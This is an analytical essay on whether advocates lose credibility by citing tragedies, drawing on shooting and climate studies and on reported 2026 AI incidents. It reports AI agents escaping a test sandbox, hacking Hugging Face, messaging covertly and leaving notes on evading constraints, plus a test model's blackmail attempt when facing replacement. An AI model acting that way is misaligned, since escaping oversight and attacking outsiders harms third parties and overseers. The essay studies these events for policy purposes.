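The answer is roughly yes, according to *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024). American participants said how likely human-caused climate change would seem to them if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that it was happening. At each level, they also rated the scientists' skill and their bias, defined as a tendency to express a position regardless of the evidence, which almost exactly describes the opportunist in the example.

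Among the 847 people who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement among scientists raised belief in climate change by an average of about 0.24 points on a 100-point scale. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. Going from 50% to 99% agreement would therefore add about 12 points of belief, seven of perceived skill and five of perceived bias.

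Individual responses varied widely around the average. About a quarter of participants believed in climate change less at 99% agreement than at 50%. When agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants lowered their belief. People who thought less of the scientists' skill as agreement rose were more likely to lower their belief, and these judgements predicted the changes in belief better than party, age or education did.

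Orchinik and colleagues also tried to improve the scientists' reputation. A paragraph on the long history of climate science raised their perceived skill by about two points and belief in climate change by slightly more. A paragraph on the rules that keep bias out of climate science had little effect on perceived bias. If this holds for advocates, evidence that they know the subject may help them more than assurances that they are impartial.

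Participants considered hypothetical levels of agreement in a single sitting, with no disaster in the news, so they judged the speaker in unusually calm conditions. In a second experiment with 1,446 people, agreement again affected belief and perceived skill but had little effect on perceived bias. The evidence that suspicion rises with persuasion is therefore weaker than the evidence that people judge the claim and the speaker together.

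#### What the model leaves out

The calculation covers one event, but audiences see the same groups respond to many. If X has the same 0.3 chance each time and the group blames it after two separate disasters, the first listener's trust falls to about 0.10. If the group declines to blame X the first time and blames it the second, trust ends at about 0.82. Earlier restraint can therefore more than offset the trust lost through a later claim. But the listener must have noticed the restraint, and news programmes seldom report that a campaign group said nothing about a disaster.

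The model also assumes that the listener hears the group whenever it speaks. But public attention surges after the most publicised shootings and then falls, so a careful statement two months later may reach hardly anyone. The model includes only trust and belief, leaving out the petition signatures, donations or laws that an early appeal might win, and the supporters who might wonder why their own side has gone quiet. A group that chose its words only to maximise trust would never blame X, and so would fail to warn people about it.

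### Offence at a breach of mourning

The model also omits anger, which is what critics usually express. Joens-Witherow notes that Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders tweeted pleas for stronger gun control almost immediately after news of the Las Vegas shooting, and drew harsh criticism. Someone who believes that the first days after a death belong to the bereaved could agree with everything in those tweets and still object to their timing.

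If offence of this kind explains the backlash, people should react worst when the tragedy is close to them. *How Do We Want Others to Decide?* (Burgoon, Henderson and Wakslak, 2013) reports an experiment that nearly tests this. The day after a shooting on the University of Texas at Austin campus, 83 students read a fictitious press release that they believed was real. It said the city's police chief was moving officers around. Depending on the version, he had based the decision on crime statistics or on the shooting, and had spoken at the campus police headquarters, a few blocks away, or at the city headquarters, several miles away. The students then wrote him anonymous feedback.

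When the chief spoke from the city headquarters, students expressed more anger if he cited the shooting than if he cited statistics (1.8 against 1.2 on a five-point scale). They also wrote roughly twice as much, but expressed no more sadness. When he spoke on campus, citing the shooting made no clear difference to their anger.

The students' anger fits the idea that the speaker breached a period of mourning, but the effect of location doesn't. If a breach of mourning explained the anger, students should have been most offended by an official who came to the scene of the shooting the next day and used the shooting to justify a policy. The evidence that location affected anger is also weak. By the usual statistical test, a pattern this strong would arise by chance about one time in ten.

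The second experiment comes closest to directly testing a politician's standing after a mass shooting. Two weeks after a gunman shot the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in Tucson, Arizona, 112 Americans read that their own representative supported a ban on high-capacity ammunition clips. Some read a quotation that justified the ban by the Tucson shooting, and others read one that cited statistics on ten mass murders since 1989. The quotation supposedly came from an interview in either Washington or the representative's local office.

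People who thought the representative had spoken in Washington were less willing to support and re-elect a representative who cited Tucson (3.98 on a seven-point scale) than one who cited the statistics (5.28). People who thought the interview was local rated the two about equally (4.53 and 4.40). The gap in the Washington groups is large, but they included only about 40 people, so its true size is very uncertain. The researchers noted that most Americans supported the ban at the time, so disagreement with the policy is unlikely to explain the lower support.

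Burgoon and colleagues attribute both results to how people think about distance. The further away someone is, the more abstractly people tend to think about them, and the more they expect that person to base decisions on general patterns. In a later experiment, participants imagined a presidential debate on eight subjects, including the national debt and standardised testing. On an average of 6.8 subjects, they preferred a candidate who relied on statistics or broad agreement to one who relied on single incidents or individual testimony. They showed this preference even though subjects such as standardised testing don't involve mourning. Some of what looks like offence at an early appeal may therefore be doubt about a politician who argues from one case, which was also Kyle Wingfield's objection after Las Vegas.

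Most of a national campaign's audience will see the latest tragedy as distant, so these results favour presenting it as part of a pattern. The statistics in the Tucson experiment were also about mass murder, so the representative who used them was still addressing the subject.

The mourning norm is also hard to follow in the United States. The NYU study of Congress counted 1,338 mass shootings between January 2021 and January 2023, or nearly two a day. Advocates who waited until no families were grieving would never speak. In practice the norm can apply only to the few shootings that get heavy coverage, which are also the ones that make people want to talk about guns.

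Silence on policy can also cause offence. Investigative Reporting Workshop's *The thoughts and prayers backlash* describes an analysis of tweets containing the phrase "thoughts and prayers". Many people used it sincerely after the Aurora and Newtown shootings. After President Obama criticised it in 2015, the tweets became angrier and more sarcastic, and many attacked the people who used it. Sincere use appeared to reach its lowest point between 2017 and 2018. Politicians who offered only condolences were following the mourning norm, which part of the public had stopped accepting.

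### Defending a view the listener already holds

Listeners may object to the timing because they dislike the conclusion. This explanation fits the climate experiments, in which resistance came mainly from Republicans and people who doubted climate change.

In the weeks after the Columbine shooting, Haider-Markel and Joslyn tested whether hearing what others blamed would affect people's own views. They asked 490 adults in Kansas by telephone who or what was most to blame. Before asking, interviewers told one randomly chosen group that many people were blaming weak gun control laws, and told another that many were blaming violence in the media. A third group heard neither suggestion. Of those who heard the suggestion about gun laws, 16.9% blamed guns, compared with 3.4% of the third group. Of those who heard the suggestion about the media, 25.9% blamed media violence, compared with 8.8% of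 the third group.

These effects are large for a single sentence, and they show that naming a cause soon after a tragedy can change what people blame. Still, parents and families remained the most common answer in every group, and the gun suggestion had a statistically significant effect only among Democrats. Haider-Markel and Joslyn concluded that such messages activate people who are already sympathetic but are unlikely to convert anyone.

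The data support a milder conclusion. Republicans and independents also seemed to blame guns more, but the groups were too small for a reliable result. For media violence, the estimated effect was about as large for Democrats as for Republicans, but less precise. So the experiment doesn't show that listeners on the other side turned against the claim. It also can't show what they thought of the speaker, because the claim was attributed only to "many people".

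Shortly before Columbine, the same researchers surveyed people about a law letting people carry concealed handguns. Republicans and independents were less supportive when the interviewer mentioned a threat to public safety than when the interviewer mentioned the right to self-defence, while Democrats' answers hardly differed.

Evidence from real shootings is also mixed. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions*, by Frey and Kirk, reports General Social Survey results that fit this explanation, except that school shootings changed the views of Republicans as well as Democrats.

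Partisans can also reach different conclusions about a speaker without being defensive. In the illustration, the listener gave X a 0.3 chance of being the cause. After hearing the same claim, a sceptic who gave it 0.05 would lower their trust in the group from 0.5 to 0.12, while someone who gave it 0.9 would lower theirs only to 0.43. Both apply the same rule, but the sceptic thinks an honest group would rarely have had reason to blame X. This may explain why liberals who doubted climate change also resisted the news stories in Dixon's experiment.

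This kind of reasoning is hard to tell from defensiveness, probably even for the listeners themselves, since people tend to find welcome conclusions plausible. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross discuss why people see more bias in others than in themselves. This tendency would help explain how politicians can seem sincere both when they call for new laws after one attack and when they condemn their opponents for doing so after the next.

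### Following party leaders

Many people first hear the charge of exploitation from a politician. After the Las Vegas shooting, Senator John Neely Kennedy of Louisiana joined his fellow Republican Mitch McConnell, telling reporters, "I don't think we should politicize it", according to CBS News. Voters may adopt the complaint from their leaders, as Brian Schaffner argued they do with opinions on gun laws.

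Leaders don't always have that much influence. Gallup asked about Columbine again at the end of April 1999, when Democrats were blaming guns and Republicans were blaming the media. Only 4% of Americans blamed guns and another 4% blamed the media, while the share blaming parents and families had doubled to 40%. In Menon's experiment, Republican participants also did not follow a Republican politician who blamed a shooting on mental illness and criminals. Dolan reports that more than 80% of the participants who read no story already thought both mental illness and criminals contributed significantly to gun violence, so the politician may have had few people left to persuade.

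Neither result concerns the accusation of exploitation itself. To test its effect, researchers would have to show everyone the same appeal after the same tragedy, add the accusation for a random half, and ask what they thought of the advocate. No such experiment seems to have been published, although one could be easy to miss because the research is spread across several fields. David Barker's remark that politicians make the accusation "because it works" therefore remains untested.

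Campbell and Kirmani's findings suggest that an accusation might work by making an ulterior motive obvious to listeners who would otherwise have missed it. If so, it should have the most effect on those who know little about the advocate. In the illustration, if the accusation reduced a listener's initial trust from 0.9 to 0.5, the same claim would raise belief in X to 0.42 instead of 0.65.

Accusers have motives too, and Republicans who call every gun control appeal political are as predictable as the Democrats who make the appeals. Listeners have as much reason to discount them. The charge should be more damaging when it comes from someone who would normally defend the advocate, which is why Ron Schurin's partial concession about fundraising after Las Vegas was more convincing than the same complaint from a Republican.

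## What happened when the AI incidents of 2026 were used to argue for regulation?

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Campaigners called for regulation within days of OpenAI's admission, and by September OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were calling for it too. Critics accused AI companies, which have money at stake, of exploiting the danger more often than they accused non-profit groups. In polls that autumn, support for regulation was at least as high as before July. The pollsters don't seem to have asked whether people trust AI safety groups.

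Critics questioned the advocates' motives and called their warnings marketing or fearmongering. Nobody had died in these incidents, so critics couldn't complain that advocates were speaking before the funerals, as they had after the Las Vegas shooting.

### From the break-in to the calls for rules

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, it had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Reuters reporting quoted by Platformer, a technology newsletter, the escape began on 9 July and the attack took place on 11 July.

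Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible, including one it hadn't yet released. The next day the German broadcaster DW ran the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), and Fortune (2026) was already asking whether the incident would lead to safety regulation. By 23 July it had "prompted fresh calls for curbs on the technology", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026).

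On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, covered both companies in a single newsletter, *AISN #78*.

The companies themselves began calling for rules in the second week of September. This account comes from AI Central, a newsletter critical of them. On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and dropped its opposition to four California bills, two of which the governor signed that Wednesday. Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company was open to slowing development.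 At the end of the week Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company.

Amodei named the Hugging Face break-in as one of two developments that had convinced him, and OpenAI's call for rules referred to models that had escaped human control during testing. People who cited a shooting in the gun debate were usually opponents of the gun lobby, but here the company whose models caused the damage was among those citing the incident.

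Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, wrote that "the very people building this technology" admitted AI could threaten humanity, Common Dreams (2026) reported. Steve Bannon, a close ally of President Trump, also wanted federal action, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

### The dispute over the cause

Soon after the Hugging Face attack, some people blamed the AI system's behaviour, others blamed the task and the training behind it, and others blamed the weak containment.

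Common Dreams, a progressive news site, collected reactions in the first days after OpenAI's admission. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, said the "AI itself was the attacker" and nobody had needed to misuse it. He concluded that the government must be able to see what AI companies are building, because testing models just before release isn't enough. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called the incident "a quintessential warning shot" and asked what more evidence of catastrophic risk anyone needed.

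David Krueger, who founded the campaign group Evitable, was angry at OpenAI. After some observers praised the company for its frankness, he replied that he would celebrate "when they stop putting my life at risk".

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected on 22 July to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control". She argued that OpenAI had directed the models to perform a task and given them the access to do it. In her view, people were confusing autonomy with a fault in the reward function, which scores a system's performance during training. She added that few people understand the limits of the isolated environments where companies test models.

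Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits blamed the engineering, calling the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", according to AI Central. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) made a similar point on the day of the disclosure, noting that models become more capable of complex attacks when developers remove their safeguards.

These explanations mostly fit together. If misalignment means that a system pursues goals or uses methods its developers didn't intend, the attack qualifies, because OpenAI set the test but didn't intend an attack on Hugging Face. A faulty reward function is one way a system can become misaligned. Khlaaf's objection is therefore stronger against the picture of a machine rebelling than against the claim that something was wrong with the model's behaviour. The reduced safeguards help explain why the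 models were willing to attack computers at all, but not why they attacked a company outside the test. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face without changing what the models tried to do.

A campaigner who blamed misalignment in the first week and a critic who blamed only containment each had a reasonable case but left out part of the explanation.

Some early details needed correcting. Fortune reported on 22 July that the models had intended to steal the answers to their test. By 29 July, OpenAI had asked two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour, according to an update to OpenAI (2026). METR reported on 26 August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that the agents seemed mainly to have been trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. It also found that about 700 of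 some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they had been exchanging messages when OpenAI believed they were isolated from one another. That makes the incident look more serious than a single program escaping its test environment. Anyone who commented in July did so about five weeks before this account appeared.

Platformer also quotes Reuters' report that an agent had left notes on how others could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints. Reuters couldn't establish whether this was connected to the Hugging Face attack. The Platformer columnist treated both the notes and the attack as misalignment problems and called dismissals of them "AI denialism".

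### What AI safety groups and others asked for

In one of the groups' first formal demands, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Alliance for Secure AI led a letter urging the Trump administration to investigate. The signers included people from the Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI, Palisade Research and CivAI. They also listed earlier events, including a 2025 test in which an Anthropic model attempted blackmail when it faced replacement. This presented the Hugging Face attack as part of a pattern, though a blackmail attempt in a controlled test is much weaker evidence of danger than an attack on a real company.

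On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, the consumer group Public Citizen published *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). The letter called the incident a "historic inflection point" and asked Congress to investigate it and to strengthen federal oversight of AI companies. Critics who want advocates to gather facts first could accept the call for an investigation more easily than the call for stronger oversight.

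The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophic risk from AI, moved faster. According to its newsletter, its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, released a video shortly after the news broke. In the newsletter, the institute stressed that nobody had asked the model to attack Hugging Face and that the same act by a person would have been a crime. It also repeated insiders' allegations that OpenAI had seen such behaviour before, which it could not confirm.

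Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who now directs a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote on 28 July, a week after the disclosure, that the attack had been "just a matter of time" and had exposed a blind spot in AI policy. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) had reported on 24 July that OpenAI faced growing calls from within the industry to explain how its models had got out.

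Hugging Face, the victim, also used the incident to argue for its cause. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident "proves a point we've long believed", that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety. Hugging Face's business depends on sharing models openly. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that he also asked for the release of the details and for $100 million in computing resources to help build cyber defences. OpenAI argued that models with strong cyber skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do.

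Nearly everyone involved therefore used the incident to support something they already believed. People seldom accused Delangue of exploiting it, perhaps because the models had attacked his company, though the Utøya survivors faced that accusation despite being victims.

### Accusations against the AI companies

The first complaints about OpenAI's motives were about how it presented the incident. On 23 July, The National (2026) quoted the security researcher Marcus Hutchins mocking the company for turning an admission into publicity. He said that if he had committed a computer crime, lawyers would have written his press release, "not my marketing team".

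By September the accusation had broadened, because the companies were now asking for rules. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three versions. The first is that companies call their products dangerous as advertising, since an AI that could kill everyone must be good enough for office work. The second is that they talk about extinction to distract people from present harms. The third, which Alexander thought the most popular, is that they want regulatory capture, meaning rules that only large and well-connected companies can meet.

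An Associated Press article of 27 September, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), examined what the two companies stood to gain. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the congressional elections were weeks away. Experts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. These are judgements about the companies' motives, but the companies did stand to gain.

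Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the distraction argument in the same article, saying that talk of existential risk was pushing aside present dangers, such as the use of AI in weapons that already kill people. According to the article, talk of more distant threats helps the companies avoid subjects such as uncontrolled hacking.

AI Central accuses the companies of using the hacking incident to get the rules they wanted. It points out that their proposals (testing standards, independent audits, incident reporting and evaluators inside companies) don't deal directly with how companies isolate dangerous tests. Large companies can afford the lawyers and compliance staff that such rules require. Developers who release their models for anyone to use would struggle more, because once a model is public there is no central organisation for an evaluator to join.

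This resembles Kyle Wingfield's complaint that gun control advocates offer remedies that don't fit the case. Whether a remedy fits is a fair question to ask of any proposal, but AI Central overstates the mismatch. An evaluator inside OpenAI could have examined how the company contained its tests, and mandatory incident reporting would have covered this incident. AI Central also traces the whole week of activity to Hugging Face, while noting that the Senate bill's sponsors cited Anthropic's disclosure that its models had assisted weapons research. The point about costs is stronger. The day after OpenAI's admission, Ricky Ho, an investment fund manager in Singapore, said that clear rules often make it easier for companies to invest, which he meant as good news for the industry.

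The companies replied by pointing to their conduct. An Anthropic spokesperson told the AP that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. An OpenAI spokesperson noted that the company had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence of sincerity than a speech because the company gives something up, but it can also impress investors and regulators, so it doesn't prove that the company is sincere.

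#### Scott Alexander's reply

Alexander, a blogger who takes AI risks seriously, published his reply on 15 October. He thought all three stories were plainly false, and his first two arguments rest on evidence anyone can check.

He begins with people who have no company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 10% or higher. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public about AI. Several others gave up money to speak, including Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI even though this could have cost him $2 million.

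He then shows that company leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei was debating the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in October 2013, when he wasn't working in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he worried publicly about an arms race between developers and hoped that organisations could cooperate, which is roughly what he proposed in 2026.

The survey and the resignations are good evidence that the fear was not invented for marketing, but weaker evidence of how a company uses it. Amodei could believe everything in his essay and still prefer rules that Anthropic can meet more easily than its smaller competitors.

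The 2013 debate refutes the claim that Amodei made up the danger to raise a share price, but it also shows that he was citing the incident for a cause he already believed in, as Murphy did after Las Vegas. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the evidence about what the models did supports the cause.

### Accusations against evaluators and non-profit groups

Donald Trump dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, the AP reported. Unlike the Republican senators after Las Vegas, he denied the danger itself. His remark applied to anyone who warned about AI, including companies and campaigners. Later in September he met several technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

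David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase implies that warning about AI has become a business. Sacks and Trump both had their own reasons to resist a slowdown, since Sacks works in the industry that produces AI companies and AI has been a major source of recent American economic growth.

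The most detailed attack on non-profit groups came on 21 September, when Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). The article describes a self-reinforcing system in which AI companies pay for evaluations, safety organisations "produce and interpret alarming incidents", donors subsidise journalists to cover the risks, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. METR is among its main targets, and the article says that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government.

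If a company chooses its own evaluator and controls what the evaluator can see, readers have reason to ask how independent the findings are. OpenAI brought in METR to assess the July incident. If the law required outside evaluators, organisations like METR would gain influence and probably income, so even non-profits can have an interest in whether such a law passes.

But the central accusation doesn't fit the event, because no safety organisation produced the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI ran the test, Hugging Face detected the attack, and METR joined the inquiry after both companies had gone public. A chief executive's opinion on immigration has no bearing on how many agents took part. The article's main example of someone moving from policing social media to governing AI is Aviv Ovadya, who advised an OpenAI grant programme in 2023. His past proposals about Trump's Facebook account are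 also irrelevant to what happened in July.

The charges against OpenAI and against campaign groups need different evidence. Someone who suspects OpenAI can look at its share sale and at who could afford to comply with its proposed rules, while checking a campaign group would mean looking at its donors, its influence and whether it ever reports good news. People also easily confuse the two kinds of organisation. Someone who hears that "AI safety" is a corporate plot may apply the accusation to Evitable or Public Citizen, although both were attacking OpenAI.

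### What the public thought

Public opinion was already on the campaigners' side. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults from 16 June to 19 July, ending two days before OpenAI's admission. In it, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, rather than too much or about the right amount. When the centre interviewed mostly the same people in February and March, 65% said too little, a difference within the margin of error.

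Pollsters asked similar questions in the autumn. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) compares results from 1–5 October with earlier ones. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) covers a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults in October.

| Question | Before OpenAI's admission | Afterwards |
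|---|---|---|
| Government does too little to regulate AI | 65% (Feb–Mar), 68% (Jun–Jul), Annenberg Public Policy Center | 76% (October), Millman |
| Want more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025), Navigator Research | 66% (early October), Navigator Research |
| AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress | 7% (December 2025), Navigator Research | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (early October), Navigator Research |

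The eight-point difference in the first row is larger than sampling error should produce, but the two surveys used different panels and slightly different wording. The USC survey was also about data centres, whose unpopularity could have affected the answers. The share saying "too little" was 58% in the summer and 68% in October among Republicans, and 80% and 86% among Democrats. If the appeals had badly backfired among Republicans, who were most exposed to Trump's "hoax" argument, their figure should have fallen.

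Other measures moved less. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the four days to 20 September. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) even found that opinion improved during a month of alarming news, from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable in September to 46% and 45% in early October.

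#### Fear of extinction depends on the wording

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6% made AI one of their top two issues. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October, 33% of adults said AI posed a "high risk" of human extinction.

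A Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September gave a much higher figure, 63%. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Someone who sees a "moderate" risk might not call extinction likely, so the rise from 27% to 63% doesn't show that opinion changed. The polls show only that a large minority was worried about extinction both before and after the incidents.

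Opinion differed by party, but without the usual opposite majorities. In the Politico poll, 58% of Kamala Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted to pause AI development. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap in September, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks "very serious".

The Quinnipiac poll bears most directly on misalignment. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. The poll came two months after an incident in which, as Wildeford emphasised, nobody had misused the system. Most people still thought of AI mainly as a tool.

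#### The incident and the warnings

The September warnings probably changed opinion more than the July incident did. Concern about AI as a political issue rose by five points between August and September and by another five by early October. The incident had drawn little public attention, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most people in its focus groups hadn't heard of the Hugging Face attack beforehand. By 20 September, 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Statements that AI safety groups made in the first week may have reached journalists and congressional staff without reaching many voters.

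Data centres, job losses and an election campaign were also in the news, so the polls can't isolate the effect of any one appeal, though they do rule out a large public swing against regulation.

Engagious, an opinion research company, came closer to testing how the incident works as an argument. It ran dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to register their reaction as they listen. Conservative and liberal men and women took part in one round on 28–29 July and another on 13 and 20 August. In the first round, Engagious used a script urging people to worry about catastrophic risk because the heads of AI companies were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives found it unconvincing. In the second round, the company replaced those warnings with the story of Hugging Face and reported that the story "had a sizable persuasive effect".

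Participants who heard the story no longer treated future dangers as far-fetched, and many were horrified. But the company gives no figures, and it had changed other parts of the script too, including an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. The incident made little difference to the policies people wanted, since participants in the first round had already supported the proposals whether or not they feared catastrophe. Conservatives remained wary of "more regulation" and preferred specific measures. Participants heard the scripts from a research company in a private session, so the test couldn't show how people would judge a campaign group that told the same story on television the day after the attack.

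#### Whom people trust

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people running AI companies, and 24% had some or a lot. In the USC survey, 71% said they did not trust big technology companies "at all" to act in society's interest, but that question was only about data centres.

People nonetheless seemed to believe the companies' warnings. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 26% of respondents to the Politico poll thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. This is the closest thing to a measure of the exploitation charge in the AI debate, and it is near the 30% of Norwegians who thought Labour had exploited the Utøya attack. The comparison is loose because the Norwegian question was about a specific party and massacre, while the Politico question was about company leaders and a general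 warning.

A company that calls its own product dangerous appears to be speaking against its interest, which would help explain how people could distrust its leaders but accept the warning. Campaign groups don't give that impression, because their purpose is to warn.

Navigator Research asked respondents to pick the three entities they trusted most to regulate AI. Forty-eight percent chose independent experts outside both government and the AI industry, 33% a new federal agency, 21% AI companies and 21% an international organisation, while 17% trusted none of those listed. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

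Some AI safety groups want to be seen as independent experts, and attacks such as the "blob" article challenge that claim. But the poll named no organisations, and respondents who pictured a university professor may feel differently about a campaigner who wants development to stop. Nobody appears to have polled trust in METR, the Future of Life Institute or AI safety groups in general, before or after July, and most Americans may have no opinion of them yet.

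## Would AI safety groups gain or lose credibility by blaming misalignment right after an incident?

A group that blames misalignment before anyone knows the cause of an incident will probably lose trust among people who had no prior opinion of the group, and it won't regain much if an inquiry later proves it right. Few supporters or opponents will change their opinion. The risk is much smaller when the developer has already admitted that its models did something it never intended, as OpenAI did in July 2026. A group can also speak just as early without naming a cause, by saying what it knows and what evidence would show misalignment.

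No published experiment appears to have measured what people think of an AI safety group after it explains an incident, so much of this section is inference by analogy. The evidence comes from shootings, storms, vaccines and a few tests of messages about AI.

### How AI incidents differ from shootings and storms

| Feature | After a shooting or storm | After an AI incident | Effect on the credibility of a group that blames misalignment early | Evidence for that effect |
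|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the cause | The weapon is obvious, and scientists can estimate climate change's part within weeks | The developer holds most of the records, and several explanations are plausible | Lowers it | Moderate, by analogy with vaccines |
| Partisanship | Strong | Weaker, but growing | Raises it, compared with gun or climate campaigners | Moderate on support for regulation, none on trust in the groups |
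| Identifiable victims | Usually | Often none | Raises it slightly, though fewer people pay attention | Weak |
| Public knowledge of the speaker | Politicians are well known | Most groups are obscure | Lowers it, because critics can describe the group first | Weak |
| Money or power to gain | Votes and donations | Donations, and influence over how governments test AI | Lowers it, but less than for an AI company | Weak for the groups themselves |
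| Earlier warnings | Usually general | Usually general | Raises it if the warning was specific | Weak, mostly reasoning |

Outsiders who want to explain an AI incident depend on the company whose system misbehaved. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety testing company Apollo Research, the day after OpenAI's admission. He called for people "to take loss of control seriously", because no human had been directing the models and nobody had intended the result. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supported his reading, describing the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But Hobbhahn was relying on facts OpenAI had just admitted, and another developer may admit less.

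Even the developer's own account didn't end the argument. *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a TechCentral.ie column, looked at the details of the breach and still blamed poor IT security and software that was copying hacker games.

AI incidents have drawn a less partisan response than mass shootings. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called Sam Altman in for a briefing. The same day, 15 Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records, according to Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter article on AI policy. Republican officials seldom respond to a mass shooting by demanding answers from gun makers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found no link between people's political ideology and their support for regulating AI.

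That may not last. By September, The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* was accusing AI safety campaigners of posing as neutral experts while seeking control, and comparing their proposals to the Paris climate agreement. If Republicans come to react to "misalignment" as they do to "climate change", groups that use the word could lose standing with them, as politicians did in Hai and Perlman's wildfire experiment.

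The July attack hurt no identifiable person, which made the story easier to ignore. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google users rarely searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots. An incident that kills people would probably bring campaigners both a larger audience and accusations of exploiting the dead. Having bereaved families speak wouldn't remove those accusations, judging by what happened to the Utøya survivors.

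People may judge a little-known safety group by the reputation of AI scientists. According to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, surveys between 2023 and 2025 found that Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they feared that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. People who confuse a safety group with the scientists who build AI might distrust both, while those who understand the difference might trust the group more because it shares their fear.

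Looking like a scientific body seems to help a group's credibility. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should determine how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations came top, ahead of technology companies. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, so it had an interest in the answer, but independent experts also came first in a Navigator Research poll a year later.

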